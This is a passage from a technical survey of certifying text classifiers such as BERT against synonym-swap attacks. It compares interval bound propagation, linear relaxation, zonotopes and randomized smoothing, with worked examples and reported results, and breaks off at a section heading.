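Shi and colleagues measured this on small transformers with 256 numbers per word, trained from scratch in the ordinary way. They let the vector of one word move by up to a distance ε and looked for the largest ε at which IBP could still certify the prediction. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that would change the prediction. They tried each position in turn, and the table gives averages over ten correctly classified sentences of up to 32 words.

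| Layers | Yelp: nearest harmful word | Yelp: certified by IBP | SST: nearest harmful word | SST: certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.658 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.103 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.628 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.090 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.590 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes with depth, but each extra layer reduces the distance that IBP can certify by a factor of between 310 and 1,410. With three layers, IBP certifies about a billionth of the distance to the nearest harmful word. In single precision, lower and upper limits this close together would round to the same value if they were near 1. Most of the gap comes from loose intervals, since Shi and colleagues' tighter method certified an average distance of 0.072 for the three-layer Yelp model.

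The number of words that can change matters much less than depth. Letting two words change at once instead of one, in sentences of up to 16 words, reduced the distance IBP could certify by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.6.

BERT has nine more layers than the deepest of these models. Even at the slowest rate of decline in the table, the certified distance would fall to about 10⁻³². This is a crude extrapolation from ten sentences per dataset, but the bounds would have to improve by dozens of orders of magnitude to be useful. BERT also represents each token with three times as many numbers, and Shi and colleagues had simplified layer normalisation to make their models easier to verify.

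### Why the intervals grow with depth

A simple calculation for a stack of layers without activation functions shows how such growth can happen. Each layer multiplies 768 numbers, as many as BERT has per token, by a matrix of random weights with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036.

Each output is a sum of 768 products with random signs. These largely cancel, so the output is about the same size as a typical input (√768 × 0.036 ≈ 1, where 0.036 is the standard deviation of the weights). IBP computes the radius using the absolute values of the weights, so nothing cancels. The average absolute weight is about 0.8 × 0.036 ≈ 0.029, so each layer makes the radius about 768 × 0.029 ≈ 22 times larger.

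Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1, the box has a radius of 0.01, and a particular swap changes every number by 0.01, up or down:

| Layers | Typical size of a number | Typical effect of the swap | True radius for the whole box | Radius computed by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 108 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 2,390 |
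| 12 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The increase to 0.22 in the first layer is real, because the box contains a point where all 768 changes push a given output in the same direction. All later growth is slack, because multiplying two of these random matrices gives a matrix whose weights are again about 0.036, so the true radius stays near 0.22 however many layers follow. By the second layer, IBP's radius is several times larger than the numbers themselves. The same formula with 500 numbers instead of 768 gives a factor of 18, which matches the tightness of 0.056 that Mao and colleagues calculated for two random layers.

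BERT differs from a stack of random matrices in having activation functions, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and trained weights. Each layer also has four matrix multiplications on its main path, two in the attention part and two after it. In Shi and colleagues' models, growth was still exponential but slower than the calculation would suggest. With 256 numbers, the factor is 12.8 per multiplication, so their measured losses correspond to between two and three multiplications per transformer layer instead of four.

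### Attention multiplies one uncertain number by another

An attention score is the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the text, so both can be uncertain. BERT splits its attention into twelve parts, called heads. Each head takes the dot product of two vectors of 64 numbers and divides it by 8.

Suppose every number in the two vectors is 1 or −1, with a radius of 0.22, the radius after one layer in the calculation above. The product of two numbers near 1 lies between 0.78² = 0.61 and 1.22² = 1.49, so its radius is 0.44. Adding 64 of these products and dividing by 8 gives the score a radius of about 3.5.

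Softmax turns wide intervals on the attention scores into near-total uncertainty about the attention weights. If a text has twenty tokens whose scores all lie between −3.5 and 3.5, the interval rule gives each token a weight between 0.005% and 98%. IBP doesn't enforce that the weights add up to 1, so if all twenty values being averaged are exactly 1, its upper bound on their weighted average is 19.7 instead of 1. The bound gets looser as the text gets longer.

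A program can remove this last kind of slack by also enforcing the rule that a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages. But with weights this uncertain, the output could still be close to the value of any token in the text.

Attention also spreads uncertainty across the text. In a CNN, a changed word affects only nearby outputs until the network averages over positions. In a transformer, every position can depend on the changed word after the first layer, so both the query and the key in every second-layer attention score are uncertain. These changes all come from the same word, but IBP treats them as if they could vary independently.

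Methods more precise than interval bounds also have trouble with these products. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) notes that linear bounds on them are valid but often too loose for precise verification.

Certified training can still work on a model with attention. Jia and colleagues trained an SNLI classifier with attention between its two input sentences and certified a large share of the test examples. This was easier than bounding BERT because the model applied attention only once and the attacker could change only one of the sentences, which left one factor in each attention score fixed.

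### Layer normalisation divides by an uncertain number

BERT applies layer normalisation repeatedly to keep the numbers for each token at a steady size. For a token with numbers x₁, …, xₙ and mean m, it computes

(xᵢ − m) / s, where s = √( average of (xⱼ − m)² + a small constant )

and then applies a learned scale and shift. The divisor s measures how spread out the numbers are. If its lower limit is close to 0, the upper limit of the result becomes very large.

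Take a token with just four numbers, 3, 1, −1 and −3. Their mean is 0, s is √5 = 2.24, and the first output is 3 / 2.24 = 1.34. Subtracting the mean is an affine map, which multiplies the radius by 1.5 when there are four numbers. Leaving out the small constant, IBP gives these limits:

| Radius of the inputs | Limits of s | Limits of the first output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 to 2.93 | 0.77 to 2.34 |
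| 1 | 1.06 to 3.64 | 0.41 to 4.24 |
| 2 | 0 to 5.10 | 0 to infinity |

With a radius of 2, each xᵢ − m could individually be 0, so the IBP bounds include the case where all of them are 0 at once. The small constant prevents division by zero, but the upper limit is still huge.

In reality, the first output cannot exceed √3, or about 1.73, whatever the four numbers are. For 768 numbers, the largest output before the learned scaling is √767, or about 27.7. Capping the bounds at this value would keep the intervals in a real BERT from reaching 10¹⁴. But the bounds would still certify nothing if every number could lie anywhere between −27.7 and 27.7.

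Shi and colleagues removed the division from a one-layer Yelp model to test how much it matters. Accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%, while the average distance their own method could certify rose from 0.019 to 0.483. The model with the division was harder to attack, since its nearest harmful word was 15.4 away, compared with 1.0 for the model without it. The method therefore certified about 0.1% of that distance with the division and 48% without it. They had to leave the division out to get usable bounds, but BERT has it in every layer. Removing it from BERT would probably require more pretraining, because the existing weights depend on it.

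### Pretrained weights come after the box

BERT's pretraining, like ordinary training, gives the network no reason to avoid weights whose effects oppose each other.

The small classifiers that Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues built in 2019 also used pretraining, in the form of word vectors that assign each word the same list of numbers in every context. A program can look up these vectors exactly and build the starting region around them, so the pretrained part does not loosen the bounds.

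BERT combines information from different words in its first layer, and the program has to compute the box before that happens. Most of BERT's pretrained weights therefore come after the box, where every multiplication can widen the intervals. These weights also make BERT more useful than a list of word vectors.

Zhou and colleagues say that both 2019 methods kept their pretrained vectors fixed during training. They suspect this was because updating one synonym's vector at a time would distort its distances to the others. With BERT, fixing the pretrained part would also fix the weights that make the intervals wide, so certified training has to change those weights.

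The changes would have to be large, because the network needs a different pattern of weights, with fewer opposing effects, and not just smaller weights. In the random stack, making the weights 22 times smaller would stop the radius from growing, but it would also shrink the signal 22-fold per layer, so the intervals would grow just as fast relative to the numbers they contain. Layer normalisation would then scale both the signal and the radius back up. Mao and colleagues' result on exact intervals shows how restrictive reducing opposing effects can be. In a two-layer network with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, no activation functions and no zero weights, exact intervals would mean that only 1,535 of the 589,824 combined signs could be chosen freely.

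A network trained from scratch can start from suitable weights, and Melis and colleagues mention a way of choosing them that keeps the growth rate of IBP's bounds constant. A defender who wants to benefit from BERT's pretraining has to start from BERT's own weights. If certified training moves them far enough to make the bounds tight, it may destroy much of what the network learned in pretraining. Nobody seems to have measured how much would be lost.

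### What the theory of intervals allows

In principle, a network that behaves like BERT could have tight interval bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ, there is a ReLU network with two properties:

- its output is within δ of the function everywhere in the region;
- for every box in the region, its interval bounds are within δ of the function's true range over that box.

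*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends this to a wide class of other activation functions.

For texts of a fixed length, a fine-tuned BERT is a continuous function of its word vectors. The theorem therefore implies that some ReLU network produces almost the same logits as BERT and has almost perfect interval bounds. If BERT classified every point in a box correctly by a clear margin, IBP could certify this other network on the same box.

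The proof doesn't provide a practical way to build such a network. A text of twenty tokens has 20 × 768 = 15,360 input numbers, and the known construction probably takes effort exponential in the size of the input domain. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would find the network or whether the network would resemble a transformer.

The negative theorem of Mirman and colleagues doesn't explain the missing BERT results either. It guarantees that intervals will fail to prove some true statement about a network's robustness, but that statement may not be about a word swap. A defender also doesn't need to prove every true statement, since a classifier with certificates for 75% of its test texts would be useful. The theorem also applies to ReLU networks, whereas the difficulties with BERT also come from products, softmax and division.

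### Whether training could narrow the bounds

Bounds that are wide before certified training may narrow during it. The small CNN of Jia and colleagues had 0.1% certified accuracy with ordinary training and 74.2% with IBP training. Their LSTM reached 63.0% on IMDB despite performing hundreds of steps on a long review, so a long chain of calculations does not by itself prevent IBP training from working. Mao and colleagues also trained CNNs of up to 13 layers with IBP, although certified accuracy on the training images was highest at seven layers.

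These networks did not have to preserve what a large pretrained model had learned. The LSTM also has gates that can shrink the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps, and its output always stays between −1 and 1.

The usual training schedule would probably need to change too. Jia and colleagues enlarge the box by equal amounts over as many as 40 passes through the data. With 20,000 reviews in batches of 32, 40 passes take 25,000 training steps. If a synonym lies at a distance of 1, the first step extends the box to a distance of 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than 50,000 times the largest distance IBP could certify for Shi and colleagues' three-layer Yelp model. The intervals would therefore be too wide from the first step. Starting with a tiny box and enlarging it by a fixed percentage per step would avoid this problem, but it might not solve the others.

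The "N.A." that Zhao and colleagues report is weak evidence on this point. They attribute it to the intervals growing with depth, but the entry doesn't show how close the model came to a certificate or whether a different schedule would have helped. Wang, Jin and colleagues did not run the experiment, but cite Shi and colleagues for the view that BERT is too challenging to verify tightly "by IBP". Shi and colleagues had written that it was too challenging for "the current technologies", which included their own tighter method. They were also writing about verifying a model, whereas certified training changes the model to make it easier to verify.

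No one seems to have successfully trained a BERT-size classifier with IBP in research from 2025 or 2026. To certify classifiers against word swaps, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) instead use a training method called *S-GBT*, which limits how sharply the output can change by penalising bounds on its first and second derivatives. They report improving certified accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods.

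The closest recent experiment with intervals uses BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million weights, about 4% as many as the smaller standard BERT. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which reports the experiment, certifies statements about what individual attention heads do instead of certifying predictions. When the first layer's results were converted to plain boxes before being passed to the second, the method certified only 43.8% of one type of statement, because the boxes discarded all relations between the numbers. A conversion that preserved more of these relations came close to the results of random sampling.

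## Tighter bounds for transformers

Linear relaxation keeps much of the dependence between numbers that interval bounds discard. For every number in the network, it computes a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the input, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the input numbers. If the network later subtracts one number from another, the parts they share cancel.

In the small classifier, both ReLUs pass on their input unchanged everywhere in the box around "good", "great" and "fine". The linear bounds are therefore exact, with h₁ = z₁ − z₂ and h₂ = z₁ + z₂, and the last step gives

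s = (z₁ + z₂) − (z₁ − z₂) − 0.4 = 2z₂ − 0.4

Since z₁ cancels, the bounds on s are 0.2 and 0.8, which is its true range over the box. These bounds certify the prediction, whereas IBP's lower bound of −0.2 could not.

A ReLU whose input x can be negative or positive has a bend, so no single line matches it. If x lies in [l, u], the straight line through the two end points lies above the ReLU:

ReLU(x) ≤ u · (x − l) / (u − l)

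Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. To see the effect, add "decent", with the vector (−0.3, 0.6), to the substitution set. The box now runs from −0.3 to 1.2 in z₁, and the input of h₁ from −0.9 to 0.9. The upper line for h₁ is 0.5(z₁ − z₂) + 0.45, while h₂ is still exactly z₁ + z₂, so

s ≥ 0.5z₁ + 1.5z₂ − 0.85

| Method | Lower limit of s |
|---|---|
| IBP | −1.3 |
| Linear bound, lowest point in the box | −0.55 |
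| Linear bound, lowest of the four words | −0.1 |

The score of "decent" is −0.1, so no sound method can certify this set. But the linear bound is much closer to the true value than the IBP bound, and it is exact if the program evaluates it only at the four real words. Interval bounds can't be evaluated at individual words because they are no longer functions of the input.

### Forward and backward passes

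A program can compute linear bounds in two directions. A forward pass works from the input to the output, bounding each number in terms of the input. A backward pass starts from the final score and replaces each layer's numbers with their bounds in terms of the previous layer, until the bounds on the score depend only on the input.

Backward passes usually give tighter bounds. Shi and colleagues explain that in a forward pass, the gap between the upper and lower functions grows with the absolute values of the weights, as in IBP. A backward pass multiplies the weights with their signs intact, so some of them cancel. Xu and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each:

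| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward pass | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward pass | −42 | 24.3 |

This method requires a lot of computation. Drawing the line above a ReLU requires l and u, and finding them with backward passes takes one pass for every l and every u in the network. Transformers require even more computation because every position in the text can depend on every other position.

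Shi and colleagues therefore combined the two directions. Their method computes bounds forward through the attention layers, expressing them in terms of the few words that may change, and backward through the other layers. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses the bounds already computed for that layer to go directly to the input. On small Yelp models with 64 numbers per word, the combination certified an average distance of 0.946 in 26 seconds. Using only backward passes gave 0.947 in 140 seconds, and using only forward passes gave 0.599 in 12 seconds.

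### Planes for a product

Attention multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers, so it needs linear bounds on a product. If x lies in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [lᵧ, uᵧ], Shi and colleagues use the planes

x · y ≥ lᵧx + lₓy − lₓlᵧ

x · y ≤ uᵧx + lₓy − lₓuᵧ

The lower plane is valid because (x − lₓ)(y − lᵧ) is never negative, and the upper plane is valid because (x − lₓ)(uᵧ − y) is never negative. Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid lower or upper plane leaves less volume between itself and the product.

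Suppose x = 1 + t and y = 1 − t, where t lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The product is 1 − t², so it lies between 0.96 and 1. IBP treats x and y as independent and gives 0.64 to 1.44. The lower plane is 0.8x + 0.8y − 0.64, which equals 0.96 because x + y is always 2. The upper plane is 1.04 + 0.4t, which is at most 1.12.

Bounding softmax requires bounds on exponentials and on division. The straight line between an exponential curve's end points bounds it from above, and any tangent bounds it from below. The tangent used has to stay above zero, because the sum of the exponentials is the denominator. For division, the method bounds 1/y in the same way and then multiplies.

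The next table shows the gain over IBP on the transformers described earlier, which represent each word with 256 numbers. The certified distance is how far one word's vector can move in any direction with a guarantee that the prediction stays the same. The percentages compare this distance with the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction.

| Layers | Yelp: certified distance | Multiple of IBP's | SST: certified distance | Multiple of IBP's |
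|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 (48%) | 1,600 | 0.454 (69%) | 1,700 |
| 2 | 0.149 (14%) | 680,000 | 0.315 (50%) | 830,000 |
| 3 | 0.072 (7%) | 100 million | 0.173 (29%) | 260 million |

Each extra layer divides the certified distance by between 1.4 and 3.2, compared with at least 310 for IBP. The decline is much slower but still exponential. If the distance halved with each further layer, a twelve-layer Yelp model would have a certified distance of about 0.0001.

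### Bounds for any network

Shi and colleagues derived their method by hand for one architecture. Xu and colleagues automated the derivation in a software library called auto_LiRPA. It treats a network as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each arrow leads from a result to an operation that uses it. Every type of operation needs only one rule, which bounds its output by linear functions of its inputs. For a lower limit on the output, the backward pass then works as follows:

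1. Give the output node a weight of 1 and all other nodes a weight of 0.
2. Pick a node only after dealing with all the later nodes that use its result.
3. Replace its result with a linear bound in terms of its inputs, using the lower bound if the node's weight is positive and the upper bound if it is negative. Add the new weights to those the inputs already have.
4. Repeat until only the inputs of the whole network have weights.

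The order in step 2 matters when a result feeds into several places, as in a transformer's shortcut connections. The program adds the weights from all these places, which may cancel, before it applies a relaxation. Xu and colleagues prove that each replacement keeps the inequality valid, so the final bound is sound.

The library can compute the ranges that the relaxations need with either a forward pass or IBP, then run one backward pass from the output. The IBP version is faster, so Xu and colleagues use it in training.

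A backward pass takes more computation when there are more classes, since each class has its own output. Xu and colleagues avoid this by directly bounding the loss, which is a single number. For a CNN on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this cut the time per epoch from 4.7 to 2.8 times that of ordinary training, compared with 1.9 times for IBP. The method saves less computation when there are only two classes, as in sentiment analysis.

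### Handling a budget of swaps

A linear lower bound on the score is a constant plus one term per word. The word w at position i contributes aᵢ · e(w), where e(w) is the word's vector and aᵢ holds the weights for that position. The remaining problem is to find the lowest total an attacker can reach by replacing at most δ words.

Xu and colleagues solve it with dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from shorter pieces of the text. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i words with exactly j of them replaced. The last of these words is either the original or a substitute, so

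g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j) + aᵢ · e(wᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + lowest aᵢ · e(w′) )

where w′ runs over the substitutes for wᵢ. If j is 0, only the original words count. The lower limit for the whole text is the smallest g(n, j) for j from 0 to δ, where n is the number of words.

Take the review "surprisingly good film", with a constant of 0.1 and these made-up contributions:

| Word | Original | Worst substitute |
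|---|---|---|
| surprisingly | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| good | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| film | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The program fills in the following table row by row:

| Words so far | No swaps | One swap | Two swaps | Three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprisingly | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – |
| surprisingly good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |
| surprisingly good film | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

For instance, the 0.1 in the last row is the smaller of 0.2 + 0.0, which keeps "film", and 0.4 − 0.3, which replaces it. The review is certified for a budget of two swaps but not three. Since the contributions add up, subtracting the δ largest drops from 0.8 gives the same result.

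With a budget of two, the simplex of Huang and colleagues would count the swap of "good" twice, giving a lower limit of 0 and no certificate. The simplex also needs an affine first layer that mixes neighbouring words. Xu and colleagues note that without such mixing, as in a transformer, the simplex gives looser bounds than letting every word change. They therefore ignore the budget in their IBP results for transformers and LSTMs.

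The dynamic programme finds the exact minimum of the linear bound, but that bound may be loose. If the ranges inside the network come from IBP, they are computed as if every word could change, regardless of the budget.

### Results with real synonyms

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on SST-2 with the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues. Their transformer has one layer and four attention heads, represents each word with 64 numbers, and takes at most 32 tokens. Like Shi and colleagues, they removed the division from layer normalisation. The table shows certified accuracy, except in the "no swaps" column, which shows clean accuracy. "Mixed" combines IBP with a backward pass.

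| Training | Bounds at test time | No swaps (%) | One swap (%) | Three swaps (%) | Six swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | Forward | 82.0 | 60.6 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary | Forward and backward | 82.0 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| Certified, IBP | IBP | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Certified, mixed | Mixed | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Replacing IBP with linear bounds, without changing the network, raises the ordinarily trained transformer's certified accuracy at one swap from 0.6% to 65.0%. The network was already robust on most of these sentences, but IBP could not prove it. However, linear bounds certified nothing for an LSTM with ordinary training.

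After certified training, the choice of bounds makes little difference. IBP certifies 76.6% of sentences against any number of listed swaps, and the mixed method adds 0.8 points. Both figures are averages over five training runs and vary by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so the difference is probably real. For the LSTM, the difference was 0.4 points, well within the variation between the LSTM's runs.

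The mixed training method also relies heavily on IBP, which it uses alone for the last 15 epochs. Over the first ten epochs, the weight on the linear bounds falls from 1 to 0, while the substitutes' vectors move from the original word's vector to their full distance from it. Xu and colleagues also trained a transformer with the linear bounds throughout, for a budget of one swap. It reached 77.0% at one swap but only 73.9% at six, so it was somewhat tuned to the smaller budget.

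These results show that IBP training can work on a transformer, at least one with a single small layer trained from scratch. Certified training lowers the model's clean accuracy by a modest 3.5 points. The certified transformer is about 15 points less accurate than BERT, which gets 93.5% on SST-2.

### Zonotopes and tighter softmax bounds

A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared dependence. It writes every number as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the small classifier, with the original three words, let z₁ = 1.0 + 0.2a and z₂ = 0.45 + 0.15b. Then

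h₁ = 0.55 + 0.2a − 0.15b

h₂ = 1.45 + 0.2a + 0.15b

s = 0.5 + 0.3b

The symbol a cancels, and s again lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A curved operation such as softmax adds new symbols to cover the approximation error, so the number of symbols grows from layer to layer.

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, a verifier that applies zonotopes to transformers. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepT saves time by reducing the number of symbols and makes its bounds more precise by requiring attention weights to add up to 1. To get exact answers instead of bounds, Liao and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of straight pieces, and gave the whole network to an optimisation solver. Their networks predict when a car will leave its lane, so the results provide little evidence about text.

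Both Shi and colleagues and DeepT bound softmax with linear functions. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) derived curved bounds and proved that they are at least as tight everywhere. Suppose two attention scores differ by at most 2 in either direction. When the scores are equal, each weight is 0.5. The linear formulas then bound the weight between 0.21 and 0.91, while the best curved ones bound it between 0.32 and 0.67. The linear upper bound is looser there than the constant 0.88 from the interval rule.

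Curved bounds are harder to use because a program can't carry them through later layers by simple substitution. Wei and colleagues designed theirs for convex optimisation, where a solver searches for the worst case subject to all the bounds at once. In their experiments on transformers, the tighter bounds again gave better results.

### Two planes instead of one

The upper plane of Shi and colleagues has a counterpart that is just as good on average:

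x · y ≤ lᵧx + uₓy − uₓlᵧ

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses both planes. In the earlier example, with x = 1 + t and y = 1 − t, the new plane is 1.04 − 0.4t. Either plane alone gives an upper limit of 1.12, but their average is 1.04 for every t.

The best bound at each point is the smaller of the two planes, which has a bend where they cross. The paper writes this bend as a ReLU and relaxes it with a line αx, as verifiers already do for ordinary ReLUs. The result is a weighted average of the planes, with weights 1 − α and α. A quick version of the method uses a simple rule to pick one plane for each product. A slower version optimises every α by gradient descent and stops once the prediction is certified.

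The experiments used transformers with up to six layers and a hidden size of 512, and TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers and a hidden size of 312. They allowed one word's vector to change, and measured the distance it moved as the sum of the absolute changes to its numbers. With six layers, the slower version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did, and with TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times as large. With one layer there was little or no gain.

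The slower version took 16 minutes on average to find the largest certifiable distance for a six-layer SST model on two NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards. The original planes took 11 seconds and the quick version took 13. For TinyBERT, the slower version took three to five minutes, depending on the dataset.

### BERT-tiny and GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also certifies whole predictions, using polynomial zonotopes. Polynomial zonotopes can contain products of symbols, so they represent the product of two uncertain numbers exactly. If x = 1 + 0.2a and y = 1 − 0.2a, their product is 1 − 0.04a², which gives the true range of 0.96 to 1.

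Repeated multiplication produces too many terms to carry through a deep network. For later layers, the method therefore approximates all the preceding layers with one linear function around the original input, plus an error term. On SST-2, it certified 95.0% of BERT-tiny's predictions in 0.7 seconds each. An attack failed on 98.0%, so at most 3% of the predictions are robust but uncertified. A linear-relaxation method certified 80.0% on a slightly altered BERT-tiny and took 11 to 12 seconds.

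GPT-2 small is the largest model in these experiments with a result for its final output. It has 124 million weights, slightly more than the smaller BERT, and predicts the next token instead of classifying text. The method certified that the top prediction would stay ahead of the other leading candidates in 45 of 50 cases, taking about 18 seconds per case. It certified 20 of 50 when the top prediction was compared with the full vocabulary.

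The paper's claim that these certificates are sound is too strong for whole models, because the method estimates the error term from sampled points and then multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny and 2 for GPT-2. If the error exceeds this estimate at a point outside the sample, the certificate can be wrong. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 tests, which is empirical evidence of soundness but doesn't prove it. The method has a proven error bound as a fallback, but the reported figures use the tighter estimate.

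### Small balls and real synonyms

Except for Xu and colleagues' SST-2 results, the experimental figures in this section are for small changes to word vectors, not word swaps.

| Source | Largest text classifier | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1 layer, 64 numbers per word | up to six words, from synonym lists |
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers, 256 numbers per word | one or two vectors, within a ball |
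| *Precise Verification of Transformers* | 6 layers, hidden size 512 | one vector, within a ball |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | BERT-tiny, 128 numbers per token | all vectors, within a very small box |

A certificate for a ball covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside the ball, and a small ball may contain no synonyms. In the BERT-tiny experiment, each number in the vectors could move by up to 0.002. According to the paper, movements of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the size of the nearest token swap. The paper excludes swaps of real tokens from its scope. The 2026 paper on planes also acknowledges that a ball may contain few meaningful words.

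Ball certificates are still useful for comparing verification methods directly, and they can show which words matter to a prediction. On SST, Shi and colleagues picked the word with the smallest certified distance in each of 100 sentences. These words had an average sentiment strength of 0.57, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (the maximum), compared with 0.01 for the words with the largest distance. Choosing words by gradient separated the two groups much less well, with averages of 0.47 and 0.40.

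Moving from balls to synonym lists requires no new theory, because a program can evaluate a finished linear bound at real words. But synonyms lie further apart, so the program has to relax every product and exponential over a wider range, which increases the gap between the lines and the true curves. Certified training overcame this problem in the one-layer transformer.

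## Certificates for BERT without interval bounds

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier using only its predictions, so it works for a network of any size or design. The defender runs the classifier on many randomly changed copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If an altered text produces mostly the same random copies as the original, it must also get mostly the same votes.

### Voting over random synonyms

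Ye and colleagues applied this idea to word swaps in SAFER. Besides its substitution set, each word has a sampling set, from which the defender draws. SAFER works as follows:

1. Replace every word in the text with a word drawn from its sampling set, with equal probability for each member.
2. Classify the result.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times. The class with the most votes is the prediction.

Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "great", and each word's sampling set has 100 members, 90 of which are in both. A draw for "good" then lands on a shared word 90% of the time, and each shared word is equally likely for "great". Let q be this overlap for the substitute that shares the fewest words. Draws at different positions are independent, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker can change R words, the defender takes the R lowest overlaps and computes

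Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

At least a share 1 − Q of the random copies is common to both texts and gets the same votes. An attack can therefore move the vote share of any class by at most Q. In the worst case, the correct class loses Q and the runner-up gains Q, so the text has a certificate if

share of the correct class − share of the runner-up > 2Q

For "surprisingly good film", suppose the overlaps are 0.95, 0.90 and 1. Their product is 0.855, so Q is 0.145. If the classifier labels 82% of the copies "positive" and 18% "negative", the gap is 0.64. This exceeds twice Q, or 0.29, so no permitted combination of swaps can change the majority label. Ye and colleagues prove that this bound is the tightest possible from the vote shares alone, because it is exact for some classifier.

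Ye and colleagues certified most IMDB reviews while letting every word change, so most of the overlaps must have been exactly 1. If every word had an overlap of 0.98 instead, Q would be 0.45 for a review of 30 words and 0.98 for one of 200. No certificate is possible once Q reaches 0.5, because even a unanimous vote gives a gap of only 1.

The method builds a word's sampling set from all the words that chains of synonyms connect to it. If this group has fewer than K = 100 members, the whole group is the sampling set for each of them. Two synonyms in such a group produce the same random copies, so swapping one for the other has no effect on the vote. In a larger group, each word's sampling set contains the 100 members most similar to it, and the overlap between synonyms' sets falls below 1.

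The choice of K therefore matters a lot, as their results for a CNN on IMDB show:

| K | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

With a larger K, more groups fit into a single sampling set and the gap between the two columns shrinks. But the random copies also contain words further from the original meaning, and accuracy falls.

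### What a statistical certificate promises

The true vote shares would require classifying every possible random copy, so the defender estimates them from a sample. For n copies, C classes and an error rate α, Ye and colleagues subtract a safety margin of

2 · √( (ln(1/α) + ln C) / (2n) )

from the measured gap. With 5,000 copies, two classes and α = 1%, the margin is 0.046. The example review clears its threshold by 0.35, so it still gets its certificate. For a text that doesn't meet the condition, an unlucky sample produces a false certificate at most 1% of the time. IBP certificates have no such error rate.

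Certifying a text this way takes 5,000 runs of BERT, one for each copy of the text, while IBP on a small network takes the equivalent of two runs. If a graphics card can classify 500 texts per second, one certificate takes 10 seconds. Later methods use 30,000 to 100,000 copies, which takes from one minute to more than three at the same speed. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies.

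The certificate applies to the vote, not to BERT. A single run of BERT on the same text may give a different answer, and an attacker may be able to change that answer. The defender therefore has to use the vote for every text, including those nobody has attacked. BERT must also be accurate on sentences full of random synonyms, so Ye and colleagues trained it on such sentences, adjusting only the top layer.

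### Random noise behind a small encoder

CISS, a method by Zhao and colleagues, combines smoothing with interval bounds. Its encoder, a small CNN, turns the text into a list of numbers. CISS adds Gaussian noise to these numbers, and a decoder passes the result to BERT. The interval bounds have to cover only the encoder, because the smoothing vote covers everything after it.

The encoder's intervals give R̂, the furthest that any permitted swap can move its output. In the small classifier, "good" has h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.5, and the intervals over its substitutes, computed word by word, are [0.2, 0.9] and [1.4, 1.5]. The largest deviations from the values for "good" are 0.4 and 0.1, so R̂ is √(0.4² + 0.1²), or about 0.41.

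If a share p of the noisy copies votes for the winning class, a standard theorem says that the majority can't change within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 1, a distance of 0.41 requires 66% of the votes. A share of 99% gives R = 2.33, and even 30,000 unanimous votes give only about 3.5 at the error rate of 0.1% that Zhao and colleagues chose.

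Training penalises the encoder whenever R̂ comes within 1 of R, so it learns to keep synonyms close together relative to the noise. The amount of noise hardly affects certified accuracy, because the encoder can scale its output to match. On Yelp, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ rose from 0.5 to 4.

### Why 87.35% and 76.45% don't compare

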